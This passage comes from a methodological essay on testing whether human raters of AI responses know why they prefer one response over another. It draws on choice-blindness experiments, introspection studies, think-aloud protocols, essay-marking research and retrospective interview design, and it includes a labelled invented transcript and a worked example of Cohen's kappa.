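In *Restoring Sight in Choice Blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) looked for people who had noticed a swap but said nothing. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in another, 23 chose between faces. Eight times per person, the computer displayed the rejected picture for five seconds in place of the chosen one, then asked participants to explain their choice. A camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30 pairs.

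With photographs, people objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84.5% afterwards, and they wrongly identified only about 3% of the other pairs as swapped. Across both experiments, they later identified 135 of the 206 swaps (65.5%) they had not objected to at the time. Most of those 135 were from the photographs. With faces, the material used in the original study, they identified only 20 of 68.

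In the memory test, someone who knows that there were swaps can identify one by seeing which picture in a pair they prefer and remembering that they explained the other. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that such inference may have inflated the numbers. The pupil measurements avoid this problem. Pupils widened more after swaps, including those that participants did not mention, than after ordinary trials. But pupil size alone correctly separated swapped from ordinary trials only 61% to 66% of the time, and an earlier team had interpreted a similar widening as mental effort in people who had noticed nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had confirmed that people were not just afraid to speak up.

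The detection rate also depends on what counts as a detection. Grassi and colleagues treated an explanation as an objection if it clearly referred to the original picture, whereas Wu required an explicit complaint. Wu's detection rate could have been as high as 43.5% under the looser rule, if all 69 justifications based on the chosen response had qualified.

People who notice a swap without saying so are less blind to it than they seem, but their stated reasons are no more reliable. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen, even though they knew they hadn't chosen it. Raters who think giving an explanation is part of the job may well do the same.

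Skilled questioning can change how much people notice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the face experiment with an expert guiding some participants through a description of their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about 20% under the original procedure. This shows that guidance helped people recognise which face they had chosen, but detecting a swap does not test whether they knew why they had chosen it.

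### Better evidence for self-knowledge

The best recent evidence that people do know their reasons comes from five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices".

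The researchers then estimated from the choices alone how much each attribute had really counted. In the standard model, the value of home A is

$$V(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the home's score on attribute $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight that the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen has a value of 0.415. One that scores 0.3 and 0.9 has a value of 0.405 and narrowly loses. Over 100 such choices, software can search for the weights that best fit what the person did. Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler strategies, such as deciding on a single attribute. Only 40% of people were best described by the full model, so earlier studies that had assumed it for everyone probably underestimated how much people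 knew.

For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about their overall strategy. Between 35% and 47% described it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

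These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the task with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers, and made it harder for the choosers to outperform them. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the choosers knew something that they could not have worked out from their choices and common sense alone. They may not have learned it through introspection, since people who already know that they hate small homes can report a high weight for size without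 observing themselves decide. But that would matter little to someone interviewing raters, as long as the reports matched the choices.

In contrast, a recent undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), found that people's reports rarely matched their choices. Farber asked 471 people to choose between foods described by nine attributes. Only 12.9% named the attribute that their choices suggested was most important to them, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. However, each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues' simulations showed that about 100 were needed to estimate accurately how much weight one person gives each attribute. Many of the mismatches may therefore come from errors in estimating the weights from so few choices, rather than from errors in people's reports.

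### From tables to long texts

Preference labelling resembles the task in these studies in that raters make many similar choices, often with a list of criteria in front of them. But the size of each home is listed in a table, while raters have to judge a response's accuracy as they read, and surface features can distort that judgment.

A rater might report the weights $w_i$ perfectly and still be wrong about the scores $a_i$. The rater who chose the formatted Everest answer because its bullet points made it look well researched could truthfully say that accuracy mattered most. Assertive wording seems to have misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study in the same way, and asking them how much they cared about accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

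The studies also asked only about attributes in the table. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes but did not ask whether that order had influenced anyone. People could therefore report accurately on size and kitchens but be unaware of effects like the one in the stocking study. Morris and colleagues accept that people may find influences harder to notice when nobody spells them out. They suggest nudging choices with subtle visual cues and testing whether people can report the change. For preference labels, that experiment would vary the bold type and length of the responses.

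I find no real contradiction between the two bodies of evidence.

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to correctly report influences that are both noticeable and plausible. The attributes in a table meet both conditions, but surface features are often either hard to notice or implausible as influences.

### When a stated reason deserves trust

Raters' reports of what they did, such as "I looked up the boiling point," deserve more trust than their claims about what caused their choice, such as "I chose it because it was accurate." Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they were paying attention to and what they intended. A browser history could also confirm that the rater looked up the boiling point.

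A person's explanation for a choice is more believable when the influence was obvious and few other plausible reasons were available. By this standard, a rater who says they rejected a response because it refused to answer is probably right. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly poor at reporting the effects of position, order and contrast with the previous item, and to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. In preference labelling, that could include a warning that a response left out.

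A rater's report that bold type did or did not matter is therefore weak evidence. When a power saw was running outside during a film, 55% of viewers said afterwards that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. Asking raters about a surface feature can make it seem like a plausible cause of their choice.

Training raters makes their reports harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people who had learned explicit rules for a judgment, such as clinicians, would often report their reasons accurately, because they could recite the rules. A rater whose guidelines put accuracy first may likewise say "accuracy" because they can recite the guidelines, whether or not they followed them. To address this, Nisbett and Wilson proposed asking people, before they see the material, how much weight they would give each factor, or asking how much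 weight a typical colleague would give it. The later report is informative only to the extent that it predicts the person's choices better than those answers do.

People's explanations become less accurate with delay, because they forget details and fill the gaps with stock explanations. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon trusted thoughts that people voice during a task more than explanations they give later. People may explain strong preferences more accurately, since participants in the experiments by Grassi and colleagues objected to swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. The confidence or detail of an explanation doesn't indicate its accuracy, as the explanations of swapped faces showed.

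Researchers also cannot easily tell which raters report their reasons accurately. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits they measured reliably predicted it, including how insightful people thought they were. To find out whether a rater's stated reasons can be trusted, researchers have to compare them with that rater's choices.

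## Having raters think aloud while they compare responses

In a think-aloud, raters say what they are thinking while they compare responses, and researchers infer their reasons afterwards instead of asking for them. Raters have little time to forget how they decided, and less need to come up with a reason that sounds good. But in the stockings study, a think-aloud would not have revealed that a pair's position on the table influenced shoppers' choices, because shoppers who never thought about position could not have mentioned it.

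### What people can put into words

Thinking aloud rests on a theory of memory proposed by Ericsson and Simon (1980) in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In this theory, people can directly report only what they are paying attention to, which they hold in short-term memory. Short-term memory has room for just a few familiar items, perhaps four, and new items push out old ones. Some items also reach long-term memory, and people can sometimes recall them later. People can only guess when asked about something they never paid attention to.

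People who multiply 17 by 45 in their heads briefly hold 7 times 45, or 315, in short-term memory and can say it aloud. People who add 3 and 4 get 7 with no intermediate steps to describe. Recognising something familiar is equally hard to describe, because it can take less than a tenth of a second and leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory. Practice makes other tasks automatic too, so an experienced rater might see at a glance that a response looks professional but be unable to say what gave that impression. However, Ericsson and Simon (1998) pointed out in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* that experts who think aloud still voice a good deal of planning and evaluation.

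The theory sorts what people say into three levels, according to how much extra thinking it takes to say it.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example from a comparison | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices a thought that is already in words | "Seventy degrees" | None |
| 2 | Finds words for a thought that is not | "It's all spread out", about the layout | Slower, but the same thoughts |
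| 3 | Selects, explains or infers something to report | "I prefer it because it's better organised" | The thoughts may change |

Ericsson and Simon predict that speaking alters thinking only when the instructions call for something people would not otherwise have attended to. Asking raters "Why did you prefer that one?" does this, because they have to search for an answer, and the search brings new thoughts into the comparison. Telling them to mention anything they notice about formatting does it too, because they then have to keep checking for it.

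Asking for reasons can also change what people choose. *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* (Hertzum and Holmegaard, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that people who must explain themselves may look for the option they can best justify instead of the best option. A rater who prefers the formatted Everest answer but can't defend it might switch to the one with the more believable temperature. The researcher would then record a careful judgment that the rater would not have made in ordinary work.

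### How much speaking changes the result

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction in a 2011 meta-analysis of experiments comparing people who spoke with people who worked silently. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, 47 of the studies, with 1,995 participants, used plain think-aloud. Speaking made tasks take longer but did not otherwise affect performance. Another 27 studies, with 875 participants, also asked for explanations. In those studies, whether people had to speak accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance.

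*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, a review of such effects, reports that the change was usually an improvement. This is a problem for someone checking preference labels, because the judgments of raters who do better than usual during the study don't show how they label on other days.

MeasuringU's *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* reports that thinking aloud slowed people by only about 20% in tests of websites and software. People who had thought aloud also rated their tasks as less easy and felt less confident, by around 5%. A shift that small could still move some raters from "much better" to "slightly better" on a graded preference scale.

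Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even if its average effect across tasks is zero. In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) gave 60 students six line graphs to interpret. Students who studied each graph silently before giving an interpretation got more graphs right than those who thought aloud. The theory predicted no difference, because the graphs were always in view and the information in them was easy to put into words. The researchers found no evidence that the result was due to the experimenter's presence or to students not summing up what they had understood, since removing the experimenter or adding a summary did not improve the performance of students who thought aloud. With only 15 students in each group, these last two comparisons could have missed a moderate difference.

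Hertzum and Holmegaard describe another exception, in which people who talked solved fewer spatial puzzles than silent people but just as many verbal ones. Because a response's wording is verbal and its layout is visual, talking may draw raters' attention to the words and reduce the influence of bullet points and bold type. A think-aloud would then understate how much formatting normally affects raters' preferences. This is a guess, but researchers can test it by having other raters judge the same pairs in silence.

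### What essay raters talked about

The closest precedent for preference labelling is essay marking, where researchers have recorded raters' thoughts for decades. *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks* (Cumming, Kantor and Powers, 2001) reports a study in which experienced raters thought aloud as they scored essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The researchers sorted the remarks into 35 kinds of decision-making behaviour. Specialists in teching English to foreign learners and specialists in native speakers' writing used much the same behaviours in similar proportions.

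The most useful study here, Lumley's (2002) *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, is also one of the smallest. Lumley recorded four reliable, experienced raters of an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. Each rater thought aloud while marking 24 short texts, with separate scores for task fulfilment, presentation, cohesion and grammar. Of their 3,747 comments during scoring, 89% concerned features named in the official scale, so by that measure the raters were following it.

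One of them then came to a text that was relevant and clear but very short. The scale did not mention length. She found that the text matched the description for a 4 on task fulfilment, and said, "I don't know why I wouldn't give it a four." She put off the decision and looked for a reason to mark the text down under cohesion, but couldn't find a good one. Finally, she went back and cut its presentation score from 4 to 3, citing "a couple of spelling errors".

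A researcher who only counted comments would have classified the remark about spelling as substance, because the scale covered spelling. But the order of the remarks makes it fairly clear that the rater reacted to the text's length first and then used the spelling errors as an excuse. Lumley concluded that raters form an impression of a text and then use the scale's wording to justify a score. He had picked texts whose earlier scores were surprising, so such struggles are probably rarer in everyday marking, but these were trained raters who were trying to follow the rules.

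It also complicates a finding in Wolfe's (2005) *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*. Wolfe recorded 36 raters scoring 24 essays each, and divided them into three groups by how closely their scores agreed with other raters'. Those who agreed most used the scoring guide's vocabulary in 47% of their evaluative comments, compared with 34% in each of the other groups. They may have absorbed the guide's standards, or they may just have learned to express their impressions in its language, as Lumley's raters did. The same doubt applies to a rater of AI responses who echoes the task guidelines.

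When a rater decides is harder to fake than the reasons they give. Wolfe counted how often raters announced a score before reaching the end of an essay. The raters who agreed most with others did so 0.42 times on average, compared with 8.33 and 6.33 times in the middle and lowest agreement groups. In preference labelling, a rater might similarly settle on Response A before reading B. That rater did not choose A by comparing the two, even if they later describe B's faults.

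The quality of the writing affects what raters talk about. Sahan and Razi found that raters of weak essays concentrated on style, grammar and mechanics, while raters of strong ones talked more about rhetoric and their general impression. Pairs of good AI responses may likewise produce vaguer talk because they contain few errors to point out. Barkaoui (2007) analysed both scores and think-aloud remarks in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* and found that the raters were the main source of variation in each. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore record more raters rather than more pairs per rater.

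### Whether speaking changed the essay scores

Most of these studies did not check whether thinking aloud changed the scores, but a later study by Barkaoui (2011) did. According to a class handout from the University of Tsukuba (2012), 25 raters scored 12 essays silently and then 12 others while thinking aloud, and repeated the exercise with a second scale. Raters who were severe when silent were mostly severe when thinking aloud, with a correlation of 0.83. But in 10 of 50 comparisons, a rater's severity under one condition differed from the statistical model's prediction, whereas chance would normally produce two or three such cases. Scores were also slightly less consistent when raters thought aloud.

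Thinking aloud may not have caused any of this. Raters always scored essays in silence first, and the two sets of essays were different, so practice, tiredness or the essays themselves could have contributed. Nineteen of the 25 raters said that thinking aloud had not affected their scores. This is only mildly reassuring, because Nisbett and Wilson found people's beliefs about what influenced their judgments to be unreliable.

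The raters' other comments are more informative because they describe what thinking aloud was like. Sixteen found it difficult or tiring. Nine said they could not voice all their thoughts, and six of those were experienced raters, which fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people do not report practised steps. Five felt that speaking had led them to explain and justify their scores more, even though the instructions told them to talk as if to themselves.

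### Running a session

The instructions should ask for thoughts and rule out explanations. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, developed theirs with advice from Ericsson. They asked people to talk constantly, from first seeing a question until answering it, without planning their words or trying to explain them, and added: "Just act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself." A version for preference labels could read:

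> Please compare these two responses as you normally would and choose the better one. As you do, say out loud whatever goes through your mind, from when you first see the request until you have chosen. You don't need to explain anything to me or speak in full sentences.

The think-aloud instructions do not mention accuracy, length or formatting, because naming any of them would suggest to raters what to look for. Raters should keep their normal task guidelines, since they work with them every day.

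Raters then need practice, because most people habitually explain themselves to a listener. Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36. Good practice speech sounds like "carry the 2", "one forty four", "let's see", rather than an explanation of how to multiply. Hertzum and Holmegaard also had people count the windows in a friend's home, name 20 animals and take a pen apart. After two or three such tasks, raters can compare one ordinary pair of responses that will not count. Sahan (2021), who collected 446 think-aloud recordings from essay raters, trained them with written guidelines and a sample video. For a check on surface features, a video of someone solving a puzzle would be safer, because raters who watch someone praise a response's accuracy will learn to say the same.

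During the session, the researcher sits out of the rater's view and says as little as possible. If the rater falls silent for more than a few seconds, a reminder such as "keep talking" is enough. The researcher avoids asking "What are you thinking about the layout?", which gives a hint, or "Why?", which requests an explanation. Ericsson and Simon show how hints weaken the evidence, using the example of someone who breaks a problem into smaller goals. If the person mentions one of these goals unprompted, that is good evidence that they used it. A "yes" to the question "Did you use this goal?" is much weaker evidence, because anyone could say yes without remembering.

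Interruptions can also be a problem when people think aloud. In Hertzum and Holmegaard's experiment, 32 people tried to crack number codes while occasional alerts called them to another task. Thinking aloud affected their performance differently depending on the type of alert, and those thinking aloud took longer to respond. A quiet room with notifications switched off avoids the problem.

The recording should capture the screen as well as the voice. A comment like "That's wrong" is hard to interpret unless the researcher can see which response was in view and how far down the rater had scrolled. Byrd and colleagues had participants read out a random number at the start, which let them match each recording to the right set of answers without using names.

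### Online sessions and silent control groups

Byrd and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud to learn how they answered trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. Most people think of first place, but the answer is second. Psychologists usually take a correct answer as a sign that someone stopped to reflect. But 19.8% of correct answers in one study came without any audible reflection, and 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers came after some. People can therefore reach the same answer through different thinking, just as raters can choose the same response for different reasons.

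In one in-person study, researchers randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or to answer silently. They detected no difference in the number of correct or tempting wrong answers, but groups of about 50 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Both groups also had to say after each question whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which may have made the control group more watchful than usual.

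When the pandemic stopped the in-person work, the team moved online and recorded another 102 people through an audio survey platform. Participants had to submit a usable recording to be paid. The recordings again showed how people had reached their answers, and the results were broadly similar. But the online study had no control group, so it cannot show whether thinking aloud alone at a computer changes people's answers.

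Participants also volunteered information that the questionnaires didn't cover. In about 27% of the in-person recordings and 17% of the online ones, people mentioned having seen at least one of the questions before, and those people did much better on the test. In a study with crossed pairs, a remark like "oh, this is one of those checks" would show the researcher that the pairs were not disguised well enough.

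A study of preference labels should improve on both designs by randomly assigning raters to speak or stay silent while they judge the same pairs. This requires more judgments than most think-aloud studies can supply. If silent raters pick the better response 60% of the time and speaking raters do so 70% of the time, a researcher needs about 360 judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each rater contributes several. Fifteen raters judging 12 pairs each provide only 180. Think-aloud judgments are harder to collect than silent ones, so researchers running a small study will usually have to accept that they could miss a difference of this size.

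### From recording to codes

The transcript should keep everything, including pauses, false starts and unfinished sentences. Lumley's transcripts marked each second of silence with a dot and labeled whether a rater was reading from the text, quoting the scale or speaking for themselves. Without such labels, an analyst can mistake a phrase the rater reads aloud from a response for the rater's own opinion.

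The next step is to split the transcript into segments. Wolfe treated each complete and independent thought as a segment. "It's longer, but is that number right?" contains two, one about length and one about accuracy. Lumley also divided by content but admitted that any division is ultimately arbitrary, so it makes sense to settle the segments before anyone codes them. Otherwise, coders who disagree about where a thought ends can appear to disagree about what it means.

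Researchers then label each segment using a codebook. Lumley tried other people's coding schemes, found them unusable and ended up with 174 codes. Researchers checking preference labels can use far fewer.

| Code | Use when the rater | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Refers to something the task asks raters to judge | "Eighty-five can't be right" |
| Surface | Refers to length, layout, tone or another feature the task does not ask about | "Ooh, bullet points" |
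| Reading difficulty | Loses their place, rereads or cannot follow | "Hang on, which one was that?" |
| Criterion meaning | Wonders or decides what "better" means | "Do they want it short?" |
| Other | Reads aloud, announces a choice or is too vague to classify | "I like this one" |

Coders will disagree most about words such as "thorough" and "detailed." One workable rule is to code the remark as substance if the rater names a point that the response covers, as surface if the rater refers only to the amount of text, and as other if it could be either. Coders should also mark whether each remark came before or after the choice, because later remarks are more likely to be justifications. They should not know which response the rater chose while they code the remarks made before the choice. Byrd and colleagues likewise had their coders rate each recording before learning the final answer.

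Two people code the same segments independently to check whether the codes depend on one person's reading. The percentage of segments they agree on can be misleading when one code is rare. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 segments is about surface, with the following invented results.

| | Coder 2: surface | Coder 2: another code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: surface | 6 | 4 | 10 |
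| Coder 1: another code | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 segments. But they would often agree even if each scattered their codes at random, because both use "surface" so seldom. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both coders would code a segment as surface with probability 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012, and both would code it as something other than surface with probability 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792. So $p_e$ is 0.804, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49. Perfect agreement would give 1 and chance agreement 0, so the coders are only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Of the 16 segments that at least one of them coded as surface, they agreed on six.

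Wolfe's coders, who had both scored essays and trained scorers, reached kappas between 0.85 and 0.93. The coders in the in-person study by Byrd and colleagues averaged 0.59 on whether someone had reconsidered an answer and 0.43 on whether they had voiced a reason for or against one. The last figure is concerning because most of the work here is picking out reasons. Researchers should calculate kappa separately for the surface code, before the coders discuss their disagreements. If it is low, they can clarify the definitions and test them on new segments. When agreement is good enough, the coders can split the remaining work. Wolfe's coders each coded two-thirds of the material, so that one-third overlapped. In larger studies, software can do some of the coding.

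### An invented transcript

The following transcript is invented. The rater is comparing two answers to the Everest question in a crossed pair where the longer response is wrong. In two sentences, Response A gives the correct temperature, 70 °C, and mentions the low air pressure. Response B gives 85 °C and the same explanation, then rephrases it for two more paragraphs without adding any facts.

| Segment | Remark | Code |
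|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Right, boiling water on Everest." | Other |
| 2 | "Seventy, okay, lower than I thought." | Substance |
| 3 | "Thin air, yep." | Substance |
| 4 | "Eighty-five. So they don't agree." | Substance |
| 5 | "Wait, have I read this bit already?" | Reading difficulty |
| 6 | "Are we going for the number, or how well it explains it?" | Criterion meaning |
| | (Six seconds of silence) | |
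| 7 | "This one really goes into it." | Other |
| 8 | "Yeah, B." | Other |
| 9 | "It explains the pressure better." | Substance, after the choice |

The sequence of segments supports a less flattering interpretation of this rater than the totals do. Four of the nine segments are about substance and none is about surface, which suggests that the rater judged the content and made an honest mistake. But in segment 4 the rater notices that the two temperatures conflict, which is the most important difference between the responses, and does nothing to find out which is right. In segment 6 the rater wonders whether the number matters. That could be real confusion about the task, or a convenient way to avoid a question the rater can't answer.

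Segment 9 sounds like a reason, but A gives the same explanation, so it can't distinguish the responses. Segment 7 is the remark closest to the decision and the vaguest. "Really goes into it" could refer to the amount of text or to points the rater believes only B covers. In segment 5, the rater notices the repetition in B but mistakes it for a lapse of attention.

The transcript shows that the rater saw both temperatures, so a clearer display would help less than time to look up the answer. It would also help to have guidelines that put a correct figure ahead of a full explanation. To find out whether B's length tipped the decision, the researcher would have to see which response the same rater prefers on other questions where the longer one is correct.

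### What silence about length means

If 20 raters work through pairs like this one and nobody mentions length, it may still have influenced their impression of a response without becoming a thought they could voice, as position did for the shoppers. Raters may also have noticed length briefly and forgotten it when the next thought came, or kept quiet because they know they aren't supposed to care about it. Some will have expressed the influence in other words, such as "really goes into it". Ericsson and Simon left feelings out of their theory, so a think-aloud is poorly suited to capturing a vague sense that one response is more impressive.

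A rater's silence about length is better evidence against a deliberate strategy. A rater who was consciously always picking the longer response, perhaps to finish faster, would probably reveal it at some point in an hour of steady talk. This holds only if the talk is steady. *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students’ Think-Aloud Protocols* notes that long pauses can mean either that people are under heavy mental load or that the task has become automatic. The six-second pause before segment 7, when the rater was apparently deciding, could mean either.

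Raters may mention length without being influenced by it. "That's a long one" may just be a comment about the reading ahead. Lumley's example is convincing because the rater remarked that the text was short, found no fault that the scale recognised and lowered a score anyway. Researchers should look for the same pattern in preference judgments, where a rater mentions a surface feature, finds no difference in substance and then chooses in line with that feature.

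### Long responses

Many raters start to read aloud when they are told to "say everything". This takes a few seconds with the two short Everest answers, but two 600-word responses take eight minutes at 150 words a minute. Raters can't voice their own thoughts while they are reading aloud. They have to wait for a pause to mention a doubt about the second sentence, and by then newer material may have pushed it out of short-term memory. The transcript ends up long but contains few of the rater's thoughts.

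Reading aloud also changes the judgment. According to the University of Tsukuba handout, Barkaoui concluded that reading aloud helps raters spot small errors but makes it harder to understand the essay as a whole. A rater who reads AI responses aloud may therefore catch more typos but miss a gap in the argument.

It is better to tell raters to read silently and speak whenever a thought occurs to them, and to use the screen recording to see where they were in the text. This leaves longer silences, which the researcher has to resist filling with reminders. Raters can instead stop after each paragraph and say what they are thinking. Their remarks then come more evenly, but they can't skim as they otherwise might. De Langis and colleagues tracked raters' reading and found that they often skipped the later parts of responses.

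When documents are as long as the legal memos in Yang and colleagues' study, a researcher might let raters read both in silence and start the think-aloud only when they begin to compare. That would save hours of transcription, but the researcher would not hear what raters think during the first reading, when Lumley's raters formed the impression they spent the rest of the session trying to justify.

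## Interviewing raters after the judgment

In a retrospective interview, raters read and choose in silence, as they normally would, and answer questions afterwards, so the interview doesn't interfere with the comparison. This also works for long responses, because raters don't have to read and talk at the same time. However, the interviewer has to rely on what raters remember.

### Recovering a choice and finding out what a word means

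An interviewer can try to reconstruct how a rater made a particular choice, or can find out what the rater takes the criterion to mean. The first is harder because the rater has to remember the comparison and also know what caused the choice. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (2004), the survey methodologists Conrad and Blair list "why" questions and questions about preferences among those that people answer poorly, and "Why did you prefer B?" is both kinds of question.

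By contrast, raters should still have their understanding of "better" or "helpful" when the interview starts, so the interviewer can test it then. For example, a developer might want responses that comfort distressed users and ask raters to pick the more "helpful" one. If a rater defines "helpful" vaguely, as "giving people what they need", the interviewer can show a new pair, in which one response consoles the user and the other lists treatment options, and ask which is more helpful. If the rater picks the list in three out of three such pairs, the interviewer has learned how the rater uses the word, even if the rater can't define it.

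Some survey researchers also doubt reports about meaning. *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions* (Presser, Couper and colleagues, 2004) describes Gordon Willis's argument that some tasks, including understanding a term, do not meet Ericsson and Simon's conditions for a valid report. People usually understand a familiar word too quickly to describe how they did it. Conrad and Blair add that someone may understand a word well enough to answer a question but struggle to define it when an interviewer asks, which can look like a misunderstanding.

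Both objections apply much less to asking for a decision about a new pair than to asking for definitions. The rater may still have settled on a meaning only during the interview. The interviewer can check for this by comparing the new decisions with the rater's earlier labels. If those labels favored comfort and the rater now picks information every time, the interview has probably changed the rater's mind.

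### Which pairs to discuss, and how soon

William Belson's mid-1960s study of how Londoners had understood seven survey questions offers an early model for such an interview. As Presser and colleagues describe it, six interviewers with two weeks' training carried out 265 interviews the day after people had answered the questions. They reminded each person of the exact question and answer, asked what the person had thought the question meant, and then asked them to work out the answer aloud, the same way they had worked it out the day before. Next, the interviewers asked prepared questions about suspected problems. Finally, they repeated the original question, and people answered it again and explained any change.

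Presser and colleagues consider the one-day gap a mistake, because later research gives little reason to think people can accurately reconstruct their thoughts from the day before. Asking about each pair as soon as the rater has judged it would rely least on memory, but the rater would then learn what the researcher cares about before judging the next pair. A reasonable compromise is to let raters judge about a dozen pairs without interruption, then immediately interview them about four of those pairs, starting with the most recent. The interviewer can ask questions about meaning later, since they depend less on remembering any one comparison.

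The four pairs should not all be suspicious ones. A useful set would include:

- a crossed pair where the rater chose the worse answer with the more attractive surface
- a crossed pair where the rater chose the better answer despite its plainer surface
- a pair the rater marked as only "slightly better"
- an ordinary pair.

Before the interview, the researcher should set a rule for selecting which judgments to discuss, or the interview will drift toward the choices that look most damning. It also helps if a colleague prepares the list and doesn't tell the interviewer which answers are correct. An interviewer who knows that the rater chose a wrong answer will find it hard to sound neutral when asking about it.

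### Reminders

The interviewer should show both responses again in their original layout, without the rater's choice marked, and first ask which one the rater chose. People will often defend a choice they never made, so if the rater names the wrong response, the interviewer should ask nothing more about how they chose. The interviewer can still use that pair for questions about meaning.

If raters normally highlight passages as they work, the highlights are a good second reminder, because raters made them while judging. Adding highlighting just for the study is riskier, because raters who have to mark something will look for something worth marking, and a factual claim is easier to mark than a general impression of thoroughness.

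A screen replay shows the order in which the rater read, where they scrolled back and how long they paused. But a rater who sees the cursor hover over a bulleted list may infer that the list mattered, as any onlooker could, without remembering whether it did. The interviewer should therefore get an unaided account first, then play the recording and ask what the rater would add or correct, and keep the two accounts separate in the transcript.

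Eye tracking can test accounts like these because it records where people looked, regardless of what they say later. In 2006, usability researchers used it to measure the validity of the accounts people give after a task, with a reminder of it in front of them. A gaze record can be used to check a rater's account of what they read first, but not their account of what decided their preference.

Analysts can use the same comparison to check individual raters. Before the replay, the interviewer asks which parts of each response the rater read closely and which they skipped, and an analyst later compares the answer with the reading record. If a rater says they weighed the two closing paragraphs against each other, but the record shows they never scrolled that far, the analyst has good reason to discount the rest of that rater's account of the pair.

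### From open questions to specific ones

Belson's interviewers asked about meaning before they asked how people had arrived at their answers. For preference labels the reverse order is safer. A rater who has just explained that "better" means "more accurate" has committed to a standard, and will be tempted to describe every choice as an application of it. A workable order is:

1. Ask which response the rater chose.
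2. Ask for an account of what they did, from first seeing the request to choosing.
3. Follow up on the rater's own words.
4. Play the recording and ask for additions or corrections.
5. Ask how sure they were when they chose.
6. After doing this for all four pairs, ask the rater to paraphrase the task and say what the criterion means.
7. Show two or three new pairs that separate the possible meanings.
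8. Only then raise features the rater has not mentioned, such as layout or length.

Questions about specific features come last because mentioning a feature may influence every later answer. Even then, an answer at step 8 is weak evidence of why the rater preferred a response, and is mostly useful for learning whether the rater noticed the feature.

The wording of the probes matters as much as their order. A neutral probe lets the rater come up with the answer, while a leading probe suggests one for the rater to agree with.

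| Purpose | Neutral probe | Leading probe |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "Take me through what you did with these two." | "Did you compare the temperatures?" |
| Following up | "You said B 'really goes into it'. Tell me more about that." | "You mean it was longer?" |
| Confidence | "How sure were you when you chose?" | "So you were fairly sure about that one?" |
| Paraphrase | "In your own words, what were you asked to decide?" | "You had to pick the more accurate one, right?" |
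| Meaning | "What would make one answer to this request better than another?" | "By 'better', did you mean better organised?" |
| Unmentioned feature | "What, if anything, did you notice about how they looked?" | "Did the bullet points make a difference?" |

Interviewers rarely stick to a list like this. Presser and colleagues report an analysis by Paul Beatty in which standard probes, such as "What were you thinking?", made up less than a tenth of what interviewers said apart from reading out the questions. The rest included requests to say more, repetitions of the person's answer for confirmation, and feedback such as "that's what I want to know". A rater can learn from such feedback which answers are welcome. Beatty also found that people had considerable trouble settling on an answer when the interviewer kept asking for more information, but little trouble when the interviewer steered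 them back to the question. An interviewer who presses a rater for detail may therefore hear doubts that the rater did not have during the judgment.

### What a leading question does to the answer

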